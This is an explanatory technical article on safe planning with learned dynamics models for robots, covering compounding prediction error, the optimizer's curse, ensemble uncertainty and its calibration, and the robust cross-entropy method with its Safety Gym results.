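# Planning safely with a learned model that may be wrong: worst-case ensembles, inflated costs and tightened constraints

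## How a planner with a learned model breaks its safety limits

Planning with a learned model is a way to control a machine, most often a robot, without writing down its physics by hand. Engineers record how the machine responds to commands and fit a model to the recordings. A program called the planner then simulates possible actions with this model and picks the ones with the best predicted outcome. In safe planning, the planner must also keep some kind of harm, such as collisions, within a limit, but it can check that limit only in simulation. Where the model is wrong, a plan can stay within the limit at every simulated step and still exceed it on the real machine.

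### A robot, a goal and some hazards

A common test is a small navigation task from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot environments. In the version used in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal circle, which then moves elsewhere. The robot should avoid vases and other circles that mark hazards. Each time step in a hazard or in contact with a vase incurs a cost of 1. The straight line to the goal often runs through a hazard, so avoiding the cost often means taking a longer route to the reward. The planner has to learn from data both how the robot moves and which states incur a cost.

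The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process. It has states s (where the robot is, how fast it moves, what surrounds it), actions a, a reward function r and a separate cost function c. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Write J_r(π) for the total reward that π earns on average over an episode and J_c(π) for the total cost it incurs on average. The task is then to

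maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ C,

where C is the limit. With C = 0 the robot must never violate the constraint. Any larger C bounds only an average: C = 0.1 permits one costly step in every ten episodes. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, class this as a relaxed notion of safety for that reason, since control engineers usually want a constraint that holds at every moment.

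The learned dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. To judge a whole plan, the planner gives the model the current state and the plan's first action, then feeds the predicted state back in with the second action, and so on to the end of the plan. This chain of predicted states is called a rollout. The plan's predicted cost is the sum of the costs of the states in the rollout.

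Under model predictive control (MPC), the planner plans a short sequence of actions (eight in Liu and colleagues' experiments), executes only the first, observes where the robot has ended up, and plans again from there. Many systems search for a good sequence at each step with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works by repeated sampling. The numbers below are Liu and colleagues' settings.

1. Start with a normal distribution over action sequences, with a mean and a variance for every action in the sequence.
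2. Draw 500 sequences from it.
3. Roll each one out in the learned model and give it a score.
4. Keep the 12 sequences with the best scores, the "elites".
5. Move the mean and variance of the distribution to match the elites.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after eight rounds or once the elites hardly differ. Return the best sequence found.

Plain CEM optimizes a single score and has no way to handle a separate limit. The simplest workaround is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the rollout enters a hazard, as Liu and colleagues did in the CEM baseline for their method.

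Whatever the search method, the planner applies the safety limit to predicted states, which can differ from the real ones. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested a planner with no safety margin on a version of the same task. The planner certified its plan as safe in the model on 97% of steps, but 57% of the 30 episodes ended with the robot in a hazard. An episode can run to 1,000 steps and ends at its first violation, so a few uncertified steps could account for some of the failures. In runs with a margin of 0.1 m or more, Younger found that 93–98% of the violations came shortly after a plan had failed the safety test in the model. The 57% therefore does not consist only of failures that followed plans certified as safe.

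### Where wrong predictions come from

Some of the error comes from noise in the system itself. A wheel slips by a different amount each time, and no amount of data will make the next slip predictable, so a model can at best predict how widely the outcomes scatter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this aleatoric uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. If the recordings contain no sharp turn at full speed, many different functions fit them equally well but predict different outcomes for such a turn. More data of the right kind resolves this uncertainty, and with unlimited data it should vanish.

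An unsuitable type of model produces a third sort of error, which more data can't remove. For example, a robot's motion changes abruptly when it bumps into a vase, and a model that can represent only smooth functions will blur that change however many bumps the recordings contain. Chua and colleagues criticize Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models that control engineers like for their uncertainty estimates, because their usual forms are poorly suited to the jumps in a robot's motion when it makes contact. The error may not show up as uncertainty. Schoellig and colleagues warn that one standard method, Bayesian linear regression, becomes overconfident when the engineer has chosen the wrong building blocks for it, because its estimated uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate while the error stays the same.

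The average size of a model's errors is also a poor guide to the danger. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that had noise in a single variable, on which the choice of goal depended. The robot ended in the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes and ran out of time in another 8. Total prediction error did not indicate which episodes would fail. The paper traces four of the failures step by step. In three of them, the corrupted variable made the robot commit to the wrong goal, and it went into the hazard. In the fourth, the robot never settled on a goal and circled until the episode ended.

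### Small errors grow along a rollout

A model that is accurate one step ahead can be far off eight steps ahead, because each prediction starts from the last one. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in a single step from a true state. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch the gap between two starting states. If the predicted state is already off by e(t) after t steps, the next step stretches that gap and adds a fresh error, so

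e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε,

and after T steps, starting from an exact observation,

e(T) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

If the one-step error is 1 cm and the horizon is eight steps, the errors add up to at most 8 cm with L = 1. With L = 1.5 the bound is 49 cm, which is more than the 40 cm width of the circular hazards in Younger's version of the task. These are worst cases, and in practice errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But an ordinary neural network isn't guaranteed to have a small L. Younger had to rescale the weights after every training update to keep L at or below 1.5.

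Training can reduce compounding error. The model in *Back on Track* (2026) learns from rollouts of its own predictions, which lengthen from 1 step to 16 during training, so that it is exposed to its own errors before the planner uses it. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) still lists compounding error among the persistent challenges.

MPC helps too, since every new observation resets the accumulated error to zero, but it cannot undo the action just taken. If the later steps of a rollout wrongly predicted a clear path, the robot may be moving too fast to stop when a new observation reveals the hazard. Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably solve this, because a short rollout may end before it reaches the hazard. Younger's planners violated the constraint less often with horizons of 20 and 30 steps than with 10, but each horizon had its own separately trained model,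 so the longer horizons may not be the reason.

### Why searching makes it worse

The model's errors can make some plans look better than they are and others worse. The planner picks the plan with the best prediction, which may look good because it is good or because the model has underestimated its cost.

A simple example shows how strong this effect, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, can be. Suppose one round of CEM samples 500 plans, each with a true cost of 1, and the model's cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The lowest of the 500 estimates will typically be about 3 standard deviations below the true cost, at roughly 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1. The planner picks that plan, although its true cost is the same as every other plan's. With only 10 plans, the lowest estimate would be about 0.54, so searching more plans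 makes the underestimate larger. Testing the plans against a limit does not prevent this by itself. If C is 0.5, about 24 of the 500 plans will pass, even though each has a true cost of twice the limit.

The problem gets worse when the model is more accurate in some places than in others. Suppose half of the 500 plans stay in familiar states, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other half enter unfamiliar ones, where it is still 0.3. The lowest estimate will be around 0.72 among the familiar plans and around 0.15 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will therefore nearly always choose an unfamiliar plan, even though all 500 are equally bad. CEM then draws its next 500 samples around the elites, which are the plans with the largest underestimates.

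In a real model, similar plans share most of their error, so the lowest estimate is less extreme than in the example, where errors are independent. An error common to all the plans does not change their ranking, but it matters when the planner compares each plan with a fixed limit. If the model underestimates every cost by the same amount, the planner still ranks the plans correctly but accepts unsafe ones.

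*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the gap between predicted and true error grows as a planner searches. A simulated robot navigated a maze, and the planner improved each plan in small steps that lowered its predicted distance from the target. At each of 720 points, the researchers reset the simulator to the same state and executed plans from different stages of the search. The true error (squared distance from the target in the model's internal coordinates) fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 steps and then stalled; after 90 steps it was 23.4. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled over the search, from 8.6 to 16.7. In a related test, action sequences taken from the recorded data had an average gap of just 1.9. These numbers do not carry over to CEM and safety costs, because they measure errors in reaching a target and come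 from a search that follows gradients. The mechanism should still apply, because a search that lowers a predicted value will do so by improving the plan or by widening the gap between the predicted and true values, whichever is easier.

Younger's results for CEM measure safety directly but are less clear. On the easier of two tasks, CEM's violation rate rose from 18% to 26% when the number of sampled plans per round increased from 512 to 65,536. Each rate comes from 120 episodes, so the rise could be due to chance. On the harder task, the rate hardly changed.

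Researchers can sometimes identify exactly which model error a planner has exploited. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) examines a robot arm's failures to pick up a cube and finds that the model predicted that missed grasps would "magically" attach the cube to the arm. Better search cannot fix this error. Retraining the model on the failed attempts reduced the problem, and success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one type of model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. This kind of retraining requires the robot to fail first, which does little harm when it misses a grasp but can cause damage when it collides with something.

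### Two older lines of work, and three responses

Engineers had methods for handling faulty models long before robots used neural networks. Robust control combines model errors and outside influences such as wind into one unknown disturbance, assumed to stay within a bounded set. The engineer designs the controller so that the constraints hold for every disturbance in the set, but not necessarily for those outside it. In operations research, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the theory of robust Markov decision processes in 2005. In these processes, the transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each next state) are known only to lie within some set, and the aim is to find the policy that does best under the least favourable probabilities in that set. If the uncertainty at each state is independent of the uncertainty elsewhere,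 the standard step-by-step method for solving decision problems still works. Both approaches require someone to specify in advance how wrong the model can be, and fitting a neural network to data does not provide that bound.

Planners that use learned models allow for the model's errors in three main ways. Worst-case planning trains an ensemble of models on the same task and rejects a plan if any of them predicts too much cost, as in the robust cross-entropy method of Liu, Zhou and colleagues. Cost inflation adds a penalty to the predicted cost that grows with the model's uncertainty, so a plan the model is less certain about needs a lower predicted cost to be chosen. Constraint tightening holds the plan to a stricter limit than the real one, leaving a margin for prediction error.

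## Estimating how wrong the model is

All three responses need an estimate of the model's error before the robot acts and the outcome is known. The usual way to get one is to train several models on the same task and measure how far their predictions differ.

### Training an ensemble

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, a bootstrapped ensemble of neural networks. With M members, it works as follows.

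1. Record N transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state.
2. For each member, draw N transitions from the recordings at random, with replacement. Some transitions will appear several times in a member's sample, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Give each member its own random initial weights and train it on its own sample.
4. To make a prediction, feed the same state and action to all M members.

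Many systems do not resample the training data. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained every ensemble member on the same data and relied on different initial weights and orderings of the training examples to make the members differ.

Write μ_m(s, a) for the next state that member m predicts. The ensemble's prediction is the average, and its disagreement u is the average squared distance from that average, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them:

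μ̄(s, a) = (1/M) Σ μ_m(s, a)

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖μ_m(s, a) − μ̄(s, a)‖²

The square root of u for each state variable gives a spread σ in the same units as the prediction. If five members predict that the robot will stop after 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 cm, the average is 12 cm, u is 2 cm² and σ is about 1.4 cm.

According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ensemble members converge to the same prediction where they have data and disagree elsewhere. Training fits every member to the recorded outcomes but doesn't constrain predictions far from them, so there each member's prediction depends on its initial weights and the data sample it happened to get.

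Disagreement can nevertheless be small where the error is large. If s′ is the true next state, then

(1/M) Σ ‖μ_m − s′‖² = ‖μ̄ − s′‖² + u.

The left side is the members' average squared error. Part of it comes from their disagreement, and the rest is the error of the ensemble's average, which the members share. If the robot in the example actually stops after 20 cm, the average is off by 8 cm, but σ is still 1.4 cm. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on neural networks that replace engineering simulations, also warns that highly correlated members produce narrow estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

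### Predicted noise is a different quantity

A single network can also output a variance. Such a probabilistic network predicts a normal distribution over the next state, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_noise, and training minimises

log σ_noise + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ_noise²)

on average over the data. The first term punishes a large standard deviation and the second punishes a small one when the outcome lies far from the mean. The minimum is where σ_noise² equals the average squared distance between outcome and prediction. Where the robot has plenty of data, σ_noise therefore measures the aleatoric uncertainty. For a turn the robot has never made, no outcome constrains σ_noise, and the network may output a small value.

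Frauenknecht and colleagues combine the two by making every ensemble member a probabilistic network. The variances the members predict represent aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between members represents epistemic uncertainty. For a single state variable, the total variance is the average of the members' σ_noise² plus u. A planner that must avoid a hazard needs the total variance, because both noise and model error can lead the robot into the hazard.

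The separation is imperfect in practice. Lutter and colleagues point out that most benchmark simulators have no noise, so any variance a network predicts there has some other source. For example, a network too small to fit the motion everywhere can predict a larger variance where it fits badly. Some methods use predicted noise as their measure of uncertainty. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. This score is low whenever every member predicts little noise, even if their means are far apart.

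A flaw in the training code can also make the predicted variance wrong. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined a released model of a four-legged robot, the uncertainty-aware version of the Robotic World Model. Its code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and minimises the sample's squared error, which on average equals (μ − s′)² + σ_noise². This expression is smallest when σ_noise is zero, whatever the real noise is. In a test on artificial data with known noise, a network trained this way predicted noise 22 times too small, while one trained with the likelihood formula above recovered the right level. The robot model's designers had taken its low predicted variance as a sign that the robot's surroundings were nearly free of randomness.

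### Gaussian processes and their confidence bounds

A Gaussian process can offer something that neural networks lack, which is a theorem about its error. The engineer first chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar the outputs should be at two inputs x and x′ (here x stands for a state and an action together). From n observations the method then computes a prediction μ_n(x) and a standard deviation σ_n(x), which is small near the data and grows away from them. In a form that Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Aditya Gopalan proved in 2017, the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ the true function f satisfies, for all x at once,

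|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ β_n σ_n(x), with β_n = B + R√(2(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B is an upper limit on how sharply f varies, as measured by the kernel. R limits the size of the noise, and γ_n is the most information that n observations could provide about f. With B = 2, R = 0.1, γ_n = 10 and δ = 0.05, β_n is about 2.5, so f lies within about 2.5 standard deviations of the prediction. With B = 4, β_n would be about 4.5.

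The engineer has to supply B and cannot certify it from data alone. For a function with a jump, such as the motion of a robot that bumps into a vase, no finite B exists under the usual continuous kernels, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also covers only one prediction step, so bounding the error of a whole rollout requires a further argument.

The other obstacle is the memory and computing time that the exact method needs. Its computing time grows with n³, where n is the number of observations. It also stores a number for every pair of observations, which takes up 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 transitions and 8 terabytes for a million. Approximations avoid storing the full table, but the bound doesn't automatically carry over to them. The bound also weakens in high dimensions. For the squared-exponential kernel, the known limit on γ_n grows like (log n)^(d+1), where d is the number of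 state and action variables. The robot in Singh's study has 45 state variables and 12 action variables, which makes the exponent 58. Gaussian processes therefore suit systems with few variables and modest amounts of data. For complex robots, Frauenknecht and colleagues favour ensembles because neural networks can learn from far larger datasets.

The belief that the members of a neural network ensemble converge as data accumulate is based on experiments. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025), which uses an ensemble's spread to decide where a soft robot should collect data next, explicitly compares neural networks with Gaussian processes on this point.

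### What an ensemble costs, and how many members to train

The computation an ensemble needs grows in proportion to the number of members, in both training and planning. With the CEM settings described earlier (500 plans, eight steps, up to eight rounds), one model makes up to 32,000 predictions before each action, and five models make up to 160,000. Running the members in parallel saves time but not computation. Designers can reduce the computation by letting the members share most of one network, as in the Robotic World Model, where the members have 89% of their parameters in common.

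Ensembles can run on systems far too large for an exact Gaussian process, but their models are not necessarily accurate. Lutter and colleagues trained five-member ensembles for five simulated systems. Planning worked nearly as well as with the true simulator on four of them. Every model failed on the fifth, a humanoid, and the planner found actions that let the figure float in mid-air.

The same study found in 2021 that the gain in reward beyond five members was marginal, and five remains a common choice. Newer evidence is mixed. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared one, three, five and seven members and saw no obvious difference among the last three. But Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found clear gains well beyond five. Their method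 trains a policy on rollouts that can run for hundreds of steps and cuts a rollout off when disagreement passes a threshold. The average scores were:

| Tasks | 100 members | 20 members | 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking (D4RL) | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| The same robots, narrower data (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| Handling objects with a robotic arm (Adroit) | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
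| Walking through a maze (AntMaze) | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 |

Ni and colleagues had tuned their other settings with 100 ensemble members, which may have disadvantaged the smaller ensembles. The long rollouts probably explain much of the difference from the 2021 study by Lutter and colleagues, who planned 19 to 125 steps ahead and used the ensemble only to average predicted rewards.

These studies measured reward, which can be high even when the ensemble's error estimate is poor. Direct measurements of the estimate come from other fields. In text classification, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that the correlation used to judge the epistemic estimate rose from 0.05 with one member to 0.29 with five, but only to 0.32 with 20. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), four models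 generally did as well as ten.

Simple statistics suggest what extra members can and cannot do. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, a spread computed from five of them is itself uncertain by about 35%, and one computed from 100 by about 7%. More members thus give a steadier estimate of the disagreement. They do nothing about the error that all members share. (A formal guarantee may require a different number of models altogether.)

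### Checking the estimate on held-out rollouts

Before relying on disagreement, an engineer can compare it with errors the model actually makes.

1. Set aside whole episodes before training. Single steps won't do, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and the model would have seen close copies of the test data.
2. Start the model from many recorded states, feed it the recorded actions, and roll it out as far as the planner looks ahead.
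3. At each step, note the spread σ and the distance between the predicted and the recorded state.
4. To check the ranking, compute Spearman's rank correlation between spread and error. It is 1 if the larger spread always goes with the larger error and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
5. To check the scale, count how often the error is smaller than σ and smaller than 2σ. For normally distributed errors of the stated size these shares, known as coverage, are 68% and 95%.
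6. Do steps 4 and 5 separately for each number of steps ahead.

Overlapping rollouts share most of their errors, so the number of independent episodes matters more than the number of rollouts. Singh found that with four independent trajectories, a comparison could not reach statistical significance even if it came out the same way on all four.

Recorded actions are also a lenient test. In the maze experiment by Liu, Fang and colleagues, the model's error was far larger on the planner's plans than on recorded actions. A fuller check runs some of the planner's plans, in a simulator if the real machine could be damaged.

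### A perfect ranking with the wrong scale

Suppose five plans each clear a hazard by 10 cm, and the planner accepts a plan if its clearance is at least twice the ensemble's spread. The spread ranks the plans perfectly by the model's error, but for every plan it is a third of the actual error.

| Plan | Spread σ | Clearance required (2σ) | Actual error, towards the hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
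| A | 1 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm | safe |
| B | 2 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm | safe |
| C | 3 cm | 6 cm | 9 cm | safe |
| D | 4 cm | 8 cm | 12 cm | enters the hazard |
| E | 5 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | enters the hazard |

The rank correlation is 1, and the planner accepts all five plans, two of which end in the hazard. If the engineer discovers the mistake and triples every spread, the required clearances become 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 cm. The planner then accepts only plan A. It also rejects B and C, which would have been safe, because a margin has to allow for errors larger than the ones that occurred.

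If errors are normally distributed and the predicted standard deviation σ is three times too small, the ±σ interval contains 26% of errors instead of 68%, and the ±2σ interval contains about 50% instead of 95%. A robot that keeps exactly 2σ away from a hazard on one side would enter it 25% of the time instead of the planned 2.3%.

Some uses of disagreement still work despite this mistake. A planner that only has to pick the least uncertain of several plans will choose correctly. If it multiplies the spread by a weight that the engineer tuned on real outcomes, the tuning can correct for the factor of three. Comparing the spread with a fixed distance or cost limit, however, requires the right scale. Correcting the scale is easy only if the same factor applies in every state and at every step of the rollout.

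### The ranking depends on the actions

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether disagreement ranks errors correctly away from the training data. The main test used five models of the same design, with different random initialisations, to predict how camera images of a simulated running robot, the Cheetah, will change. The models make these predictions in an internal code for the image, and Vakalis compared their disagreement with their prediction error over five steps. The rank correlation was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719) when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, and 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080) when the actions were random.

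A follow-up varied the starting situation and the actions independently, and the ranking got worse as either moved away from what the task policy would produce. This is a problem for planning because the first round of CEM samples from a broad distribution, and many of the sampled action sequences probably look more like random actions than like a trained policy's. The ensemble would then be least informative about the plans that most need checking.

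Vakalis also tried to improve the ranking by adding a score for how far a state lies from the training data. Within the first family of models, the combination ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone. It ranked them slightly worse when applied unchanged to two other families, where the correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388. The gap between 0.417 and 0.776 also means that a good ranking in one type of model is weak evidence of a good ranking in another. All of these tests used the same robot and provide no evidence about scale.

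### The scale drifts along the rollout

Singh's study of the four-legged robot measured both properties on ten recorded 20-second episodes, cut into 20 non-overlapping trajectories. At 100 steps, the rollout length that the original method uses, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Part of this correlation arises because errors grow with every step, so a step counter would also rank them fairly well, although it could not help choose between plans of equal length. Singh found that disagreement ranked errors better than a step counter at every horizon from eight steps on.

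The spread was far too small. Only 16% of the errors were smaller than the spread after one step, and only 4.6% after 100 steps, whereas a calibrated estimate would give 68%. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

Two design choices account for part of the shortfall. The members share most of their network, so they can differ only in how they use the shared part's output. The released code also averages the five predictions after each step and gives every member the average as its next input. The disagreement at step 100 therefore reflects only one step's difference, while the error has built up over a hundred steps. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on unseen episodes, again with separate rollouts.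 Coverage was 42% for members that shared a network and 48% for fully independent ones.

No single factor can correct a spread that is 6.6 times too small at one step and 42 times too small later. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth, which is close to the procedure behind conformal margins. This brought coverage of ±σ to within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. Coverage of ±2σ reached only 84% at 100 steps, because very large errors, which matter most for safety, were more common than a normal distribution predicts. On models that Singh trained and then tested on unseen episodes, the factors restored calibration in only 72 of 180 cases.

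The evidence comes from one robot with one gait. Singh trained no policy, so the study does not show how much harm the wrong scale would do. Nobody recorded which data the released model was trained on. If that data included the test episodes, the model's coverage at 100 steps is probably even lower on new episodes.

### Disagreement can fall while the error grows

Singh's spread grew too slowly, but Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found one that shrank in *Biased Dreams*. They studied the model inside Dreamer, a family of systems that learn from camera images by compressing each image into an internal state and predicting how that state will change. On four simulated control tasks, they trained a five-member ensemble to predict the next internal state. They then started 50-step rollouts from the states where the members agreed most and least. To measure the true error, they executed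 the same actions in the simulator and compared the robot's body positions with those decoded from the model.

In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high, as it should, but quickly fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the physical error kept growing. Berger and colleagues think the model pulls its rollouts back towards states that are common in the training data, where the members agree, whether or not the real robot would go there. Their evidence for this pull is a set of two-dimensional plots, which they call observations rather than definitive findings. In their comparison, the rollout of a model that worked directly with positions and velocities became unstable from an unfamiliar state, and its disagreement stayed high.

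A planner could keep the highest disagreement along a rollout instead of the latest value, which would preserve the warning from the first few steps. This would not help with rollouts that start in familiar states, where disagreement stayed low while the error grew. The model also systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues did not measure safety costs, but the same drift toward familiar states could hide them. If nearly all the training data show a robot running upright, all five ensemble members may predict that it is running upright again after the real robot has fallen.

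## Rejecting plans that any model in the ensemble finds unsafe

The robust cross-entropy method (RCE) of Liu and colleagues simulates each plan separately in every member of the ensemble and counts harm against the plan even if only one member predicts it. A planner that uses the ensemble's spread instead reduces the predictions to one number, and it still needs a rule for how much clearance a given spread requires.

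The planner therefore needs no calibrated σ, but at least one member has to predict the harm. In the earlier example, five members predicted that the robot would stop after 10 to 14 cm, but it stopped after 20 cm. If a hazard began at 16 cm, every member would predict that the robot stops short of it. RCE would accept the plan, and the robot would end up 4 cm inside the hazard.

### How the method scores and selects plans

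Take a plan of T actions and an ensemble of M models, and write s_m(t) for the state that model m predicts after t steps. RCE gives the plan a reward R and a cost W:

R = Σ_t γ^(t−1) · (1/M) Σ_m r(s_m(t))

W = Σ_t β^(t−1) · max_m c(s_m(t))

Here t runs from 1 to T, and c is the cost of a single state, either 0 or 1. The discount factors γ and β make later steps count for less. Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.98 for the reward and β to 0.4 for the cost.

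The reward is an average over the models, because a wrong reward estimate only loses time. The cost at each step is the highest that any model predicts. Each model continues from its own earlier predictions, so their predictions can diverge along the rollout, unlike those in the code that Singh examined. The networks predict the next state without a variance, so W accounts for epistemic uncertainty but not for randomness in the system.

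The search works like plain CEM, with a different rule for choosing the elites from the 500 plans sampled in each round.

1. Compute R and W for each plan.
2. Collect the plans whose W is within the limit. These are the feasible plans.
3. If there are any, rank them by R and keep the best 12, or all of them if there are fewer than 12.
4. If there are none, keep the 12 plans with the lowest W.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the plan with the highest R among those it kept. If no plan was feasible, those are the 12 plans with the lowest cost, and the one it returns may not have the lowest cost of the 12.

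### One round with three models and four plans

Suppose a robot stands in front of a hazard, and the planner compares four plans that turn away from it by different angles. Each plan has three steps, so with β = 0.4 the steps have weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The three models predict these costs for steps 1, 2 and 3:

| Plan | Turn | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
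| A | 0° | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 10° | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 20° | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 40° | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 |

For plan B, the highest cost is 0 at step 1, 1 at step 2 (from model 2) and 1 at step 3 (from model 3), so W = 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56. If we used the mean over the models instead of the maximum, the step costs would be 0, 1/3 and 1/3, and the total would be 0.19.

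| Plan | Cost with the maximum | Cost with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the planner keeps two plans per round. If it uses the maximum over the ensemble, only C and D pass, so the next round samples turns around 30°, and the best plan so far is C. If it uses the mean, B also passes. The planner then keeps B and C because they have the highest reward, samples the next round around 15°, and ranks B first, although two of the three models predict that B leads into the hazard.

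The example also shows that W can exceed the cost that any single model predicts. Model 2 predicts a cost of 0.4 for plan B and model 3 predicts 0.16, but W is their sum, 0.56, because it takes the maximum separately at each step.

If the limit is zero, only plan D passes, whether the planner uses the mean or the maximum, because an average of zeros and ones is zero only if every entry is zero. Both tests then reject every plan that any model predicts is unsafe. Using the maximum instead of the mean can change the result only when the limit is above zero or when the planner has to rank plans that have all failed.

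Liu and colleagues do not give a number for the limit in their algorithm, but they write the planning problem with the condition c = 0 at every step, and they describe step 4 as the rule for when every sample violates at least one constraint. Both suggest the limit is zero. If so, the protection comes from requiring that no model predicts a violation, and the maximum in the formula matters only in step 4.

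### Filtering instead of penalising

RCE adapts constrained CEM, a method from *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018). Constrained CEM samples whole policies, each a small neural network, and simulates each one to estimate its average reward and cost. If enough policies meet the cost limit to fill the elite set, the search keeps the most rewarding of these. Otherwise it keeps the policies with the lowest cost. Earlier cross-entropy planners discarded every sample that broke a constraint, so they had nothing to learn from when all the samples failed.

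Wen and Topcu proved that their search converges under certain technical conditions, though possibly only to a local optimum. The proof requires the number of samples to keep growing from round to round, so it doesn't cover a planner like RCE, which has to choose an action after at most eight rounds of 500 samples.

The planner could instead use a penalty, ranking all plans by reward minus λ times cost, with a large λ. Liu and colleagues argue that this works badly near hazards, where few of the sampled plans are safe. If only five of the 500 plans are safe, a penalised search still keeps 12 elites, and the seven unsafe ones pull the mean of the next distribution towards the hazard. RCE keeps only the five safe plans. In the example above with a limit of zero, the penalised search would keep C and D and sample around 30°, while RCE would keep only D and sample around 40°.

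The argument applies only when safe plans are scarce. If at least 12 plans have zero cost and λ is large enough to outweigh any difference in reward, the penalised search ranks all the zero-cost plans first, in order of reward, and so keeps the same 12 plans as a filter with a limit of zero would. With a smaller λ, a high enough reward can offset an unsafe plan's penalty. A filter prevents this without requiring the engineer to find a large enough λ.

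Keeping only the safe plans as elites has a drawback too. If only one plan passes, the distribution fitted to it has no variance. Because the search stops once the elites hardly vary, it would end with that plan even if a slightly different one were just as safe and much faster. Wen and Topcu's rule avoids this by always keeping a full set of elites, but some of them may be unsafe.

Wen and Topcu also compared their method, constrained CEM, with a fixed penalty. A simulated robot had to reach a goal region without entering a bad region in at least half of its runs. They used TRPO, a standard gradient-based method, to maximise reward minus 100 times the cost. The resulting policies either violated the constraint or met it by a wide margin, and constrained CEM earned more reward than any of those that met it. This fits the case for filtering, but the two methods also search differently, which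 could explain some of the difference in results.

### Results in Safety Gym

Liu and colleagues tested RCE on the navigation task described at the start, with two robots (Point and Car) and two levels of difficulty. The ensemble had four networks for the Point robot and five for the Car, each trained on a different 80% of the data. The robot first took 5,000 random steps to collect data, and the networks continued to train on the data it collected afterwards.

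Two baselines, penalised CEM and random shooting, used the same kinds of models. Random shooting drew 5,000 plans at random and picked the one with the best penalised score. The table gives the number of costly steps in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three random seeds.

| Task | RCE | Penalised CEM | Random shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
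| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

RCE had fewer violations than penalised CEM on every task, by a factor of 3 to 15, and earned slightly less reward. The paper describes the violation rates as near zero, which is fair for the easier level, but on Point Goal 2 the robot violated the constraint on 2.3% of its steps. The table gives no spread between seeds, but the gaps are so large and consistent that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

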